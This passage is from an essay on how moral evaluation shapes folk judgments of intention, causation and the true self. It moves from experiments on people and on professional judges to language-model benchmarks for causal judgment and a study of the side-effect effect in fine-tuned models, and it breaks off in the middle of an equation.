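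The third experiment used the stories about an assassin or a robber. Its 139 participants saw more weakness of will when the character had decided to stop but went back to crime (5.73 out of 9) than when he had decided to continue but stopped (2.74). In the fourth experiment, 327 people gave less blame for impulsive bad acts than for deliberate ones (7.24 and 7.93 out of 9), but about as much praise for impulsive good acts as for deliberate ones (6.66 and 6.96). They also thought that impulsive bad acts reflected the true self less than deliberate bad acts did.

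In each experiment, answers about the true self statistically accounted for part of the effect. The evidence about weakness of will is less convincing than this result suggests, because people on average did not agree that returning to crime went against the man's true self. Their average rating was 3.42 out of 9, only slightly higher than the 2.67 for giving up crime.

In their fifth experiment, Newman and colleagues directly changed beliefs about the true self. They told 570 people either that John sometimes did good things but was "a fundamentally evil person" deep down, or that he sometimes did bad things but was fundamentally good. Participants then read one of the earlier stories with John as the main character. Those told he was evil deep down were more willing to call him happy while he lived a bad life (*d* = 0.53) and to blame him for impulsive wrongdoing (*d* = 0.35). The effects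 on judgments of weakness of will (*d* = 0.16) and of whether he valued discrimination (*d* = 0.10) were small.

Newman and colleagues found a reliable effect overall and no reliable difference among the four judgments. But if they divided participants evenly, only about 140 people made each judgment, too few to distinguish effects of 0.10 or 0.16 from zero. The difference they were trying to explain in the study of Jim was much larger, with a *d* of about 1.1, so the fifth experiment does little to show that the true self explains judgments about valuing.

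The evidence is better for happiness, but there may be a simpler explanation. The second experiment asked whether the character *felt* differently deep down, and people who said she did may have only meant that she was unhappy. Kneer and Haybron argue that people take extreme wickedness as a sign of inner turmoil, whatever the story says about the character's mood. They also point out that people in the *True happiness* studies still considered the bad characters happy, rating them well above the midpoint.

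*The Folk Concept of the Good Life* reports experiments on people who mistreat outsiders in ways their own society accepts. Judging a character to be bad made most participants much less willing to say that the character had a good life, but did not affect their judgments of happiness. This supports Kneer and Haybron, since readers have little reason to suspect inner turmoil in someone whose society accepts what they do. However, in one study in *True happiness*, beliefs about the character's psychological state did not explain the effect of morality on judgments of happiness. The effect also persisted when people read both versions of a story (6.48 and 5.63). Morality may therefore affect judgments of happiness mainly when the wrongdoing is extreme.

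The true-self account does not extend to intention or cause. Faraci and Shoemaker point out that it seems to predict the wrong answers about the chairman. Newman and colleagues suspect that intention works differently, because people can regard the chairman as hostile to the environment and still believe that he has a better self underneath. The account also does not apply to machines. Even if people thought a lever's malfunction was contrary to its true nature, that would be no reason to call the lever more of a cause.

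The account does better with disagreement between judges. It correctly predicts that liberals and conservatives will disagree about Mark, the Christian who is attracted to men. It also predicts that they will disagree about what Mark values and whether he would show weakness of will by acting on his attraction, but none of the five experiments tested these two predictions.

### Blame and approval

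A simpler proposal is that people give whichever answer makes someone they disapprove of look worse, or someone they approve of look better. The chairman looks worse if he knew about the harm, and the captain looks worse if he wasn't forced. Calling someone happy can sound like a compliment, and people may not want to compliment a nurse who poisons children. Unlike the other two accounts, this proposal can also explain the inflated totals that Ames and Fiske found.

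The story about John is evidence against the idea that people were reluctant to compliment a bad man. If they were, they should have been least willing to call John happy when he was evil to the core, but they rated this John as happier than the one with a good heart. The story about Jim is also evidence against this idea. The Jim who feels a pull toward equality is a convinced racist, so people who disapprove of him should not want to credit him with valuing equality.

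Good outcomes raise a similar difficulty. If approval made people generous, they would say that the chairman helped the environment intentionally, but most do not. Dislike of the chairman does not seem to explain why they withhold credit, because they do say that an equally callous executive broke the Nazi law intentionally. Blame also cannot explain why people single out a malfunctioning lever as a cause, or why breaking a rule makes someone *less* of a cause when either of two people's actions would have been enough to produce the outcome. All three proposals predict that judges with different values will disagree, so such disagreement does not help decide between them.

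Kirfel and Phillips found that an agent's ignorance weakens the influence of norms on judgments of freedom and happiness as well as intention and cause, which suggests that many of these effects have something in common. Blame and relevant alternatives can both explain this finding, so it does not favor blame. For happiness, another possible explanation is that a character who doesn't know she is doing wrong has less reason for inner turmoil.

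### Two groups of effects

The evidence fits two phenomena better than one or three. Judgments of intention, cause, freedom, and doing versus allowing seem to belong together. In all four, people connect an agent more closely with bad conduct, and imagining alternatives has a similar but smaller effect. The four are fairly loosely related, because people compare attitudes when they judge intention and events when they judge cause. Sytsma's objection also leaves open how much of the effect on judgments of cause depends on relevance itself.

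The effect of moral judgments on beliefs about the true self seems to be a separate phenomenon. The effect on valuing runs in the same direction, but the evidence that beliefs about the true self produce it is weak. The effect on happiness could belong with these two, or it could come mostly from what readers infer about a wicked person's mind. The effect on knowledge runs in the same direction as the effect on intention, but these experiments did not test whether relevant alternatives explain it.

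Both groups of effects could still come from a general tendency to treat what is good as the normal case. When a professor takes a pen, people imagine him leaving it, and when a cruel man becomes kind, they think he has become who he really was. Phillips and colleagues and Newman and colleagues tested different people on each judgment, so their results cannot show whether the same individuals have both tendencies. Giving the same people matched pairs about intention, cause and the true self would help settle this. If one tendency causes all three effects, people who show a large effect on one judgment should tend to show large effects on the others.

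## Mistake, ambiguity or part of the meaning

Even if psychologists proved that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and that rules change which alternatives they imagine, it would still be unclear whether people who call Dana, and not Lee, the cause of the power cut are making a mistake. The philosopher Hanno Sauer separates three questions about effects of this kind: how to go about explaining them, which explanation is right, and whether the pattern of answers is legitimate or an error. Answering one does not automatically answer the others. For example, psychologists can explain why people add up a bill correctly as well as why they get it wrong, so explaining a judgment does not settle whether it is correct.

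### Knobe's argument for the competence account

The best-known argument that the pattern is legitimate comes from Knobe's 2010 article. In outline, it runs as follows.

1. People answer descriptive questions differently when the valence of a case changes, although the described facts stay the same.
2. The difference is systematic, and it appears in people who use the words competently.
3. No distorting process, such as a wish to blame someone, accounts for it.
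4. Evaluation therefore belongs to the competence that people use when they answer.

A competence here is an underlying ability, as distinct from whatever interferes with its use. Knobe allows that it might consist of the criteria people associate with a concept, or of the answers they would give with enough mental resources and no bias. He illustrates interference with Bill, who learns that John has slept with his girlfriend and concludes that John's poetry was never any good. Jealousy has changed Bill's opinion of the poems, but whether the poet slept with his girlfriend is not one of his criteria for good poetry. Knobe thinks that moral judgment affects the use of "intentionally" and "cause" differently, because it is part of the criteria for applying them.

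The journal published his article with replies from other researchers, several of whom dispute the first premise. The two stories have nearly the same wording, but they may lead readers to different beliefs about the chairman. Lombrozo and Uttich regard norm violations as evidence about a person's mind, and argue that people who respond to them are acting as good scientists rather than as moralists or biased scientists. Such inferences explain only part of the difference in how people judge the two chairmen, so the premise still holds for the rest.

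Steve Guglielmo objects that Knobe neither defines nor measures the moral judgment that is supposed to come first. People stop calling the harm intentional if the chairman did not know about it or regretted it. If the badness of his act affects their answers, they must already have considered his knowledge and attitude when they judged it bad. The moving default avoids most of this difficulty because people can decide how someone ought to feel about harming the environment before they know anything about this chairman.

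The second premise is well supported for the chairman, but a systematic pattern doesn't necessarily show how an underlying ability works. The philosopher Paul Egré describes an experiment in which pregnant women read about a woman whose child had either a 1 in 28 or a 1 in 307 chance of having Down's syndrome or insomnia. They rated the 1 in 307 chance of Down's syndrome as higher than the 1 in 28 chance of insomnia. Few people would conclude from this that arithmetic involves values. Egré thinks that words like "high," "many" and "cause" are sensitive to norms, while the ability to compare numbers is not. On this view, evaluation can be part of what a word means without affecting how people understand the facts.

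Cova, Dupoux and Jacob tested a similar idea in their reply. They asked 40 people who had read one of the chairman stories to predict which of three equally profitable programs he would choose. One had no effect on the environment, while the other two, one harmful and one helpful, each cost ten dollars more. Among readers of the harm version, 90% predicted the program with no effect and nobody predicted the harmful one. Among readers of the help version, 80% predicted the program with no effect. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but readers evidently understood that both chairmen were indifferent. Their evaluation seems to have changed how they described that indifference, but not what they expected the chairman to do.

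### Distortion and where a competence ends

Knobe supports the third premise by ruling out rival explanations. He cites the patients with weaker emotional reactions, who still show the side-effect effect, and a study in which people generally judged intention faster than blame. In an unpublished experiment, Keys and Pizarro described the chairman as nice or nasty, which changed how much people blamed him but not whether they thought he acted intentionally. Hitchcock and Knobe also tested a case in which breaking a norm led to a good outcome. People still picked the person who broke the norm as the cause, which a wish to justify blame does not easily explain.

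Later evidence is less favorable to this argument. In *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, Strohmaier and Kneer report five experiments with 1,446 lay people and legal professionals. Both groups judged that morally bad directors brought about a harmful side effect more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than morally good ones did. This result conflicts with Keys and Pizarro's. Together with the finding that a green cap made a smoker seem more of a cause, it shows that distortion accounts for some of the difference. The premise must therefore be weakened to the claim that no known distortion accounts for all of the difference, and the conclusion must be weakened to match. Evaluation may belong to the competence while blame also distorts the answers.

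Joshua Alexander, Ron Mallon and Jonathan Weinberg raise a more basic objection, which would stand even if all three premises were true. They argue that without an agreed account of what these judgments are for, the boundary between processes inside a competence and those outside it is a stipulation. Knobe places the wish to blame and the rules of conversation outside, and the selection of relevant alternatives inside. But selecting alternatives is a matter of where people direct their attention, which linguists would not normally treat as part of a word's meaning. The lack of an agreed boundary helps to explain why people who accept the same experimental results can still disagree about whether those results reveal a bias.

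The philosopher Neil Levy accepts that norms pervade the ability people use to judge causes, but denies that they are part of the concept of cause. Scientists share their results and use formal methods and blind trials, which filter out the influence of norms, and nobody thinks they are misusing the word "cause." Levy infers that the ordinary concept is the neutral one. He suspects that people would choose it if asked, though he did not test this.

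An example from another reply, by the economist Herbert Gintis, suggests that experts would not always choose a concept of cause that is free of norms. A machine seizes up for lack of oil. One mechanism burned the amount of oil it was designed to burn. Another, which should have burned none, malfunctioned and burned the same amount. Gintis says that the second mechanism caused the failure, and that inspectors who say so make no moral judgment. They do rely on a functional norm, about how each mechanism should work, and it is hard to see why they should give that up to be more scientific. Engineers can measure what the failure depended on without any norm, but they need one to say which part was at fault.

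As this example suggests, the evaluation need not be moral. *Three Ambiguities in the Knobe Effect* (McGuire 2014) discusses a story of Knobe's in which a film executive approves a profitable policy that will make the studio's movies artistically worse or, in another version, better. In the first version, 54% said he made the movies worse intentionally, compared with 18% who said he made them better intentionally in the second. Eric Mandelbaum and David Ripley argue that morality matters only because it shapes what people expect of others. They tested this with stories about a chess player who foresees, but does not care, that she will capture a rook or lose one. The answers leaned in the predicted direction, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Either moral expectations have more influence than others, or something besides expectation also affects people's judgments.

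### Cruel acts and true scientists

Philosophers have described two ways a single word can both describe and evaluate. One is by expressing a thick concept, a term Bernard Williams made familiar for concepts that do both at once. Calling a guard cruel conveys that he makes people suffer and also condemns him for it, and it would be puzzling to add that there was nothing bad about his cruelty. Some philosophers think the description can be separated from the condemnation. Others doubt that anyone who did not share the evaluative outlook could tell which new acts would count as cruel.

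People may need to make an evaluation to decide whether "intentionally" or "cause" applies, but using the word does not express that evaluation, as using a thick word like "cruel" does. Saying that someone watered a plant intentionally neither praises nor condemns them. "Cause" expresses no fixed attitude either, since a vaccine can cause immunity and a virus can cause a fever. In this respect both words are closer to "cold," as in the comparison with coffee and beer.

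Dual character concepts, which Knobe described with Sandeep Prasada and George Newman, have two sets of criteria. For "scientist", the first set concerns what a person does, such as running experiments and publishing the results. The second concerns the values this work is meant to serve, such as following the evidence wherever it leads. A researcher who publishes whatever a sponsor wants meets only the first set, so people can say that she is a scientist in one sense but not a true scientist. They can also say that an amateur who has never worked in a laboratory but cares only about getting the answer right is a true scientist, though not a scientist in the first sense. Neither statement is a mistake, because people are applying a different set of criteria in each sense.

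This model fits the true self fairly well. Readers who say that the miser is not who Scrooge truly is still accept that the miser is Scrooge. But people largely agree about which values belong to science, while liberals and conservatives apply different values when they judge the true self of Mark, the Christian who is attracted to men. The model explains why people can give both a descriptive and an evaluative answer, but not whose values the evaluative answer should use.

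"Cause" fits this pattern less well. People might say that Lee's heater was one cause of the power cut but that Dana's was the real cause. "Real" seems to work here like "true" in "true scientist," except that Dana's heater stands out because switching it on fell short of a standard, while a true scientist lives up to an ideal of science. A "truly intentional" act is just a clearly intentional one, and there is no ideal of intentional action for it to live up to.

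### Four signs of error

The structure of a concept does not settle whether people are applying it correctly, so other evidence is needed. One sign of error would be that people who see both versions of a story say their judgments of the two should not differ. If they think a dress code should not affect judgments about who caused a fire, but it affects their own, they are not following their own standard. This test is imperfect, because some people may give matching answers just to look consistent, and a bias can persist even when people compare the two versions.

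Another sign would be that the difference disappears once the question is disambiguated. In that case, people were answering an evaluative question and were not confused about the facts. Whoever records their answer as a descriptive one is mistaken.

A difference in causal judgments that follows an irrelevant norm is the most direct evidence of bias. No plausible purpose for the concept of a cause would make the color of a trash bag matter, for example. But this argument needs an independent reason for calling the norm irrelevant, because otherwise a defender of the bias account could dismiss every norm as irrelevant.

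Finally, the difference might persist in trained judges who reject it. Similarly, someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer, which is a reason to call the appearance an illusion. But if trained judges show the difference and approve of it, their agreement supports the competence account instead.

### The professional judges

Criminal law is a good place to look for such experts, because it usually requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a harmful act. The US Model Penal Code distinguishes acting with the purpose of causing harm from acting while knowing that harm will follow. A judge who sometimes treated knowledge as enough for intention would blur that distinction. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde therefore gave both chairman stories to 36 French judges with an average of almost 17 years'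 experience.

The judges answered much as the public does. Of the 36 judges, 86% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 11% said he helped it intentionally. When Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde counted only each judge's answer to the first story they read, the figures were 84% and 6%. In a separate study of 59 French lawyers, the figures were 59% and 21%.

Although the judges saw both stories, 78% gave different answers to them. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde call these answers inconsistent, but that assumes that the correct concept of intention ignores valence, which is the point in dispute. Since a judge's job is to treat like cases alike, the different answers look more like a distinction the judges accept than a mistake they would take back.

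In a second experiment, 32 other judges read about a mayor who approves a highway without caring about the environment. In one version, the construction temporarily disturbs some animals, and in the other it kills them. On a seven-point scale, the judges' agreement that he harmed the environment intentionally averaged 3.33 when the animals recovered and 5.18 when they died. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde regard this as a serious problem for competence accounts. If severity counts, whether someone broke a vase intentionally could depend on how much the vase was worth. The moving default could accommodate the result, since people ought to oppose killing animals more strongly than disturbing them. But if the law worked this way, courts would determine a defendant's state of mind partly by the size of the damage.

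However, the severity effect may not be real. Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suspected that some people do not regard a temporary disturbance as harm. They repeated the highway experiment with 80 advanced law students in Germany and found a small difference (4.20 against 4.95), which was no longer reliable after they excluded five students who said that the environment had not been harmed. This analysis is less informative than it seems, because only students who had denied that the harm was intentional could give that answer, so excluding them was bound to raise the lower average. Among 80 lay people, the difference was larger (4.48 against 6.00), and it remained after excluding the one person who saw no harm.

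Their next experiment used four stories with clear harm in both versions. In one, a hospital's patients lose either a tenth of their hearing or all of it. Neither the 194 law students nor the 200 lay people rated the worse harm as reliably more intentional. But they also saw little difference in how bad the harms were. The law students' harm ratings averaged 5.44 and 5.75 out of 7 for the two versions. A sharper contrast might still produce the effect, although Strohmaier and Kneer also found that severity had a limited and inconsistent influence.

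The side-effect effect in judges is much clearer, but nobody has shown that the judges reject it. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde did not ask them which concept of intention they endorse or tell them to answer as they would in court, and they list both as questions for later research. Judges might have good legal grounds for accepting the effect. Prochownik and colleagues point out that some forms of intent in German law cover harm that a defendant foresaw but did not want. In his reply to Knobe, Hindriks notes that criminal courts may infer intent from foresight, but in practice do so only for harmful consequences. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde's study therefore shows that legal training does not remove the effect, but it does not show that the effect is a mistake.

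### Intention

The verdict may differ between concepts. Hindriks argues against looking for one explanation of all these effects, because "intentionally" concerns an agent's frame of mind and "cause" does not. The four signs of error also do not all appear for the same concepts.

For intention, most of the evidence favors treating evaluation as part of the meaning. The judges still answered differently about the two stories when they saw both, and the English students who each read 24 stories showed the same difference. Comparing stories had more effect in Nichols and Ulatowski's study, so some people may use a neutral concept. Giving people another way to condemn the chairman hardly changed their answers.

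People answer differently when the question changes. Most deny that harming the environment was the chairman's *intention*, and they do not predict that he would go out of his way to do it again. So when people say "he harmed it intentionally", they do not mean "he was trying to harm it", and they have not misunderstood the chairman. The influence of a director's bad character is harder to defend. It is a bias added to a mostly legitimate effect, unless readers reasonably infer from his character that he cared less about this particular harm.

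### Cause

Causal judgments show the clearest signs of error. In Güver and Kneer's experiments, irrelevant rules about caps and trash bags raised causal ratings, and the effect shrank or nearly disappeared when people could compare the stories. The part of the effect that comparison removed is a mistake by people's own standards.

Rules that bear on the outcome, by contrast, are a legitimate influence on which of the factors that mattered people select as *the* cause. The smoking ban and the rules about balls and paddles still had a sizable influence on people who could compare cases. Picking out the factor that should have been otherwise also helps anyone who wants to prevent the next power cut, or an engineer with a seized machine.

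Ambiguity may still explain the influence of these relevant rules. Samland and Waldmann's results suggest that some people take the question about cause to be about who is accountable, and the influence of norms disappeared in the experiment where people learned about the causes trial by trial. Norms are also irrelevant to the plainer question of whether the fuse would have blown without Dana's heater. There is no evidence on this from trained judges, because the French study did not ask what caused the harm.

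### The true self

The four tests are hardest to apply to the true self. Participants in the studies by Newman and colleagues, and in Lee and Feldman's replication, read about changes for the better and for the worse and still connected the true self more closely with improvement. But they never saw the same change in both directions. In a cleaner comparison, liberals and conservatives would read both stories about Mark and say whether his two sets of feelings deserve the same treatment.

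Disambiguating the question removes the disagreement about Mark only by asking a different question. It is also unclear what an irrelevant norm would be, since readers apply their own values. The Buddhist Tibetans are the closest example of judges who reject the pattern, because their religion denies that the self exists. But they still ranked moral traits as central to a person, and their religion does not deny the importance of morality to the self.

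Evaluation is therefore part of what people mean by "true self," more fully than it is part of what they mean by "intentionally" or "cause." A liberal and a conservative who disagree about Mark's true self may both be using the phrase correctly. But either would be mistaken to think they had discovered something about Mark that someone with different values should accept on the same evidence.

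## Language models and benchmarks that score the typical human answer

Researchers have turned many of these experiments into questions for language model benchmarks, which are sets of problems with an answer key. If the key comes from an experiment on norms, the most common human answer counts as correct, even if the people who gave it were making a mistake.

### Turning experiments into an answer key

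BIG-Bench, a large collection of such tests, includes a task on causal judgment. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the task contains 190 stories from 30 papers, with labels based on how people answered in the original experiments. BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder tasks, keeps 187 of the stories. Of these, 141 have a question about cause and 46 have one about intention.

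Each item in the Hard version, including those about intention, begins, "How would a typical person answer each of the following questions about causation?" Many of the characters are familiar. The correct answer is "yes" for the executive who harms the environment and "no" for both the board that helps it and Jake, who hits the bull's-eye after his hand slips.

One item is based on the story of the two wires, in which a short circuit occurs only if both wires touch the battery, but only the black one is supposed to touch it. The question is whether the black wire caused the short circuit. The answer scored as correct is "no," even though the short circuit depended on the black wire just as much as on the red one.

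The labels for two items about trains depart even further from counterfactual dependence. Billy and Suzy both have a green signal and drive onto an old bridge at the same moment, and it collapses. In one item, the bridge fails only under both trains, so it would have stood without Billy, yet the correct answer to whether he caused the collapse is "no". In the other, either train is heavy enough on its own, so the bridge would have fallen without him, yet the correct answer is "yes". This fits the ratings that Icard and colleagues collected for stories in which nobody broke a rule, where people rated Billy as slightly more of a cause when one person was enough to bring about the outcome. If the labels come from ratings like these, they turn a difference of less than a point on a seven-point scale into opposite correct answers.

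The labels are still accurate, because the items are about what a typical person would say. A model can represent the short circuit as depending on both wires and still correctly predict that most people will deny that the black one caused it. It is therefore a mistake to treat a high score as evidence that the model understands causes.

Some labels are doubtful even as predictions of the typical human answer. In two items, a hedgehog takes pencils without knowing about a rule against it. The texts differ only in that one has "does not know" and the other "did not know," yet the hedgehog is labeled as the cause of the problem in one and not in the other. The two labels could come from children and adults, who answered differently in the original research, but the items do not mention age. In a third item, the hedgehog knows the rule and the label is "no," although both children and adults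 tended to blame a hedgehog who knew. Another item uses the story of Alice and Zoe, without any rule about logging in, to test whether Zoe caused the empty email. The label is "no," although most readers in the experiment by Reuter and colleagues said that both women caused it. That label may come from a different study of the same story, but a model has no means of determining which study's result to predict.

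People score 69.6% on the Hard version on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this low figure to the conversion of votes into yes/no labels, which treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote. If 70% of people answer "yes" to an item, someone who gives their own opinion has a 70% chance of matching the label. A person's expected score is therefore the average size of the majority, and majorities averaging 70% would produce a score close to 69.6%. A model can beat that figure by predicting majority answers well, even without better information about wires or bridges than people have.

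### Allowing for disagreement

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, kept more of the disagreement. They collected 144 causal stories from published papers and asked 25 people a yes/no question about each. They labeled a story ambiguous when between 40% and 60% of the answers were "yes." This left 46 stories labeled ambiguous, almost a third of the total, with 48 labeled "yes" and 50 labeled "no."

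Even these labels are uncertain, because 25 people is a small sample. If 65% of the population would say "yes" to a story, a sample of 25 would still land in the ambiguous range about 37% of the time by chance.

Nie and colleagues called the rate at which models matched people "agreement" rather than "accuracy" because they did not want to imply that more agreement is always better. GPT-4, the best model in their main comparison, agreed with people on 43.1% of the causal stories, compared with about a third expected from guessing among three answers. The researchers also estimated how much each feature of a story changed the answers. People were roughly 25 percentage points more likely to say "yes" when the event they were asked about was abnormal. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 responded to abnormality more strongly than people did, while several small models did not respond to it at all. These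 estimates are less reliable than results from matched pairs because the stories come from different papers and differ in more than normality.

Google researchers later built a harder benchmark, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), partly from the same stories. They used 142 of the stories and asked models for "the answer the majority of people would give," or "Ambiguous" if people would split about evenly. They added 58 questions about whether an event was necessary or sufficient for an outcome.

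The two parts have very different answer keys. For the added questions, three experts on causal reasoning discussed each case until they agreed, and changed six answers. In one case, Alice and Bob both order Carol to shoot at a window, and Carol would have obeyed either of them. The original key counted Alice as necessary for the broken window, but the experts decided that her order was not necessary, since Bob had given the same one. Experts can settle whether something was necessary by this kind of argument, but finding out what most people would say requires a survey.

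Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, correctly answered 71% of the questions about necessary and sufficient causes and 45% of those about the majority's opinion. It got 44 of the 45 ambiguous stories wrong. It made fewer mistakes when the majority answer was "yes" (10 in 48) than when it was "no" (24 in 49).

Kazemi and colleagues attribute some of these mistakes to a failure to grasp the role of norms. Their example is a version of the Alice and Zoe story in which Zoe breaks the rule and the two logins delete some spam emails that contain viruses. Gemini concluded that Alice was a cause because the deletion needed both logins. Kazemi and colleagues object that people would tend to name only Zoe, and that the model missed this because it applied "straightforward causal reasoning."

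The criticism is odd, because Gemini reasoned correctly about what the deletion depended on. The prompt asked for the majority's answer, so a wrong prediction would deserve criticism, but Gemini's "yes" for Alice matches the correct answer in the same paper's list of examples. Perhaps the 25 people gave Alice credit because deleting viruses is good. BIG-Bench Hard has nearly the same story, with Billy and Suzy in place of Zoe and Alice, but its correct answer for the person who followed the rule is "no."

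More reasoning did not help much on these questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, and GPT-4o, which does not, both scored 54.0% on the combined set of 200 questions. On a task that involved counting objects in a long list, o3-mini scored 90.0% and GPT-4o 6.5%. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have made little progress in "softer" skills. Another possible explanation is that a model cannot work out how 25 people voted on a story by reasoning about it for longer.

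### Writing the norm into the method

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the match with human answers by giving models an explicit procedure. A model lists the events in a story, then judges whether each was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm, and whether someone did it knowingly. A fixed algorithm turns these judgments into a "yes" or "no."

Where several factors were needed together, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

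1. If the factor in question broke a norm, or was the deliberate act of someone who could foresee a bad outcome, answer "yes."
2. Otherwise, compare the factors by when they occurred, and answer "yes" only if this one is clearly the most responsible.
3. If neither condition holds, answer "no."

The algorithm gives a "yes" for the red wire at the first step. It gives a "no" for the black wire, because that wire broke no norm and touched the battery at the same time as the red one. For the power cut, it would count Dana's heater as a cause but not Lee's, even though a model following the algorithm would already have recorded that Lee's heater was necessary.

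The procedure raised GPT-4's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 66.8% to 75.5%. The whole gain came from questions about cause, where its score rose from 62.5% to 74.6%. Its score on questions about intention fell slightly, from 80.2% to 78.3%. Without help, all six models in this comparison matched the labels more often for intention than for cause. People may agree more about intention, as they do in the chairman story. The models may also have seen that famous story in their training data.

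The algorithm matches the experiments less well when either of two simultaneous factors would have been enough to cause the outcome. It then answers "yes" for whichever factor is most responsible, judged by norms and intentions. That would presumably be the rule-breaker, but Icard and colleagues found that people see someone as *less* of a cause in such cases when that person broke a rule.

Zhang and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, HCR-Bench, with 1,093 items. They removed the questions about intention and some flawed or duplicate stories from BIG-Bench Hard, which left 133 items, and made 30 more by asking about a different event in an existing story. GPT-4o then rewrote 155 of these 163 items six times each, with new settings and characters but the same structure. Each rewrite kept the label of its original.

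Humans validated the labels of the original stories at most, although Zhang and colleagues describe the benchmark's labels as human-validated. No survey established what people think of the 930 rewritten stories. The researchers checked these by running their own algorithm on each story's recorded features, and it gave the expected answer every time. They then used the same algorithm to improve models' scores on the same stories. A model that uses it and identifies the same features as the researchers will therefore match the labels of the rewritten stories, even if people would answer differently. When four people tried 100 items from the benchmark, they matched the labels 60% to 69% of the time.

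Without the algorithm, models that reason at length did worse than the others on HCR-Bench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.1% and QwQ-32B 55.0%, only slightly better than the 53.8% they would have scored by always answering "yes." The algorithm raised their scores to 69.7% and 67.2%. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that reflection needs guidance from theory. It could also mean that careful reasoning leads a model to count every necessary factor as a cause, which often conflicts with the labels.

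*Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues, December 2026) uses the 187 questions to test a different way of structuring a model's reasoning. One model summarizes each problem from an objective, a subjective and a conceptual standpoint. A second model criticizes the summary, and the process can repeat up to four times. In one problem, Brown rolls a die hoping to detonate a bomb. After one round, the summary described the roll as a normal, permissible action, and the model answered "no." After further rounds, the summary focused on Brown's goal, and the answer changed to "yes."

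The full process raised the score of GPT-4.1 nano from 61.5% to 64.7%, and two smaller models improved from 49.2% to 56.1% and from 52.4% to 54.5%. These results are modest. Answering "yes" every time would score 51.9%, because the error rates that Sarhan and colleagues report imply 97 "yes" labels and 90 "no" labels. Unlike Gemini, all three models denied causes and intentions too often. Even with the full process, GPT-4.1 nano said "yes" to only 39% of the questions where that was the correct answer.

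Sarhan and colleagues chose small models because they have more room to improve. The other tests in this section used models that are now at least a year old. The scores therefore don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would answer.

The tests also ask for different things, as the table shows.

| Test | What the question asks | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, causal judgment | What a typical person would answer | Published experiments |
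| Kazemi and colleagues, 142 stories | What the majority would answer, or whether people would be split | Votes by 25 people per story |
| Kazemi and colleagues, 58 questions | Whether an event was necessary or sufficient | Agreement among three experts |
| HCR-Bench | Whether one event caused another | Mostly BIG-Bench Hard labels, carried over to rewritten stories |

HCR-Bench has the most misleading combination of questions and answer key. Its questions have the form "Did this cause that?", but its key contains what people supposedly think. Unless the prompt asks for the typical opinion, an engineer who asks whether the black wire caused the short circuit could take "no" to mean that moving the wire would not have prevented it, rather than as a prediction about what people think. Developers who train a model on these labels without mentioning the typical person would teach it to answer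 questions about causes with what most people would supposedly say.

### The side-effect effect before and after fine-tuning

A model can pick up human patterns of judgment even if nobody trains it on these benchmarks. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, usually on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, so that it responds helpfully to questions. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the side-effect effect appears during pretraining or fine-tuning.

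The researchers used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring at all. The model answers the question "Did Bill intentionally cause the death of babies?" with a number from 0 to 10. The prompt does not mention a typical person. Each model answered every scenario 283 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The table gives the difference between the average ratings for harmful and helpful side effects.

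| Model | Gap after pretraining | Gap after fine-tuning | Harm, after fine-tuning | Help, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 | 6.97 | 5.27 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 | 7.76 | 4.68 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 8.06 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 8.15 | 6.55 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 9.92 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | 9.83 | 3.76 |

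(The number after each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) For comparison, 22 people in an earlier study rated harm at 7.62 and help at 4.47, a gap of 3.15, but they read only 20 of the 80 scenarios.

The firmest result is that fine-tuning increased the gap in all six models. Whether the pretrained models lacked the effect is less clear. A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions, so it may write a plausible number after "Answer:" without using the story much. Its average ratings of harm and help would then be close together whatever it had learned about the word "intentionally." Raimondi and colleagues could have checked this with undisputed cases, such as a man who trips and a man who throws a punch. If the pretrained models rated those two about the same, their small gaps would not be evidence about how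 they treat side effects.

Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may already be latent after pretraining and that fine-tuning amplifies it. They did not separate training on example answers from training on people's preferences, so either could be responsible.

They also say that models often amplify human biases, but their own results are mixed. The gap in the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models was only about half the human gap, while in the largest Gemma model it was almost twice the human gap. The Gemma gap covers 61% of the scale, and people showed a gap of about the same size in one online experiment with the chairman story. However, that story produces an unusually large effect, while the Gemma figure is an average over 80 scenarios.

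### Replacing half a model

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to find where in the models the effect arises, and to remove it. These models process text in a series of layers. Each layer adds its own contribution to a running total, called the residual stream, and passes the total on to the next. If $h^{(0)}$ is the input and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the layers' contributions, the total after layer $l$ is

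$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_l$$

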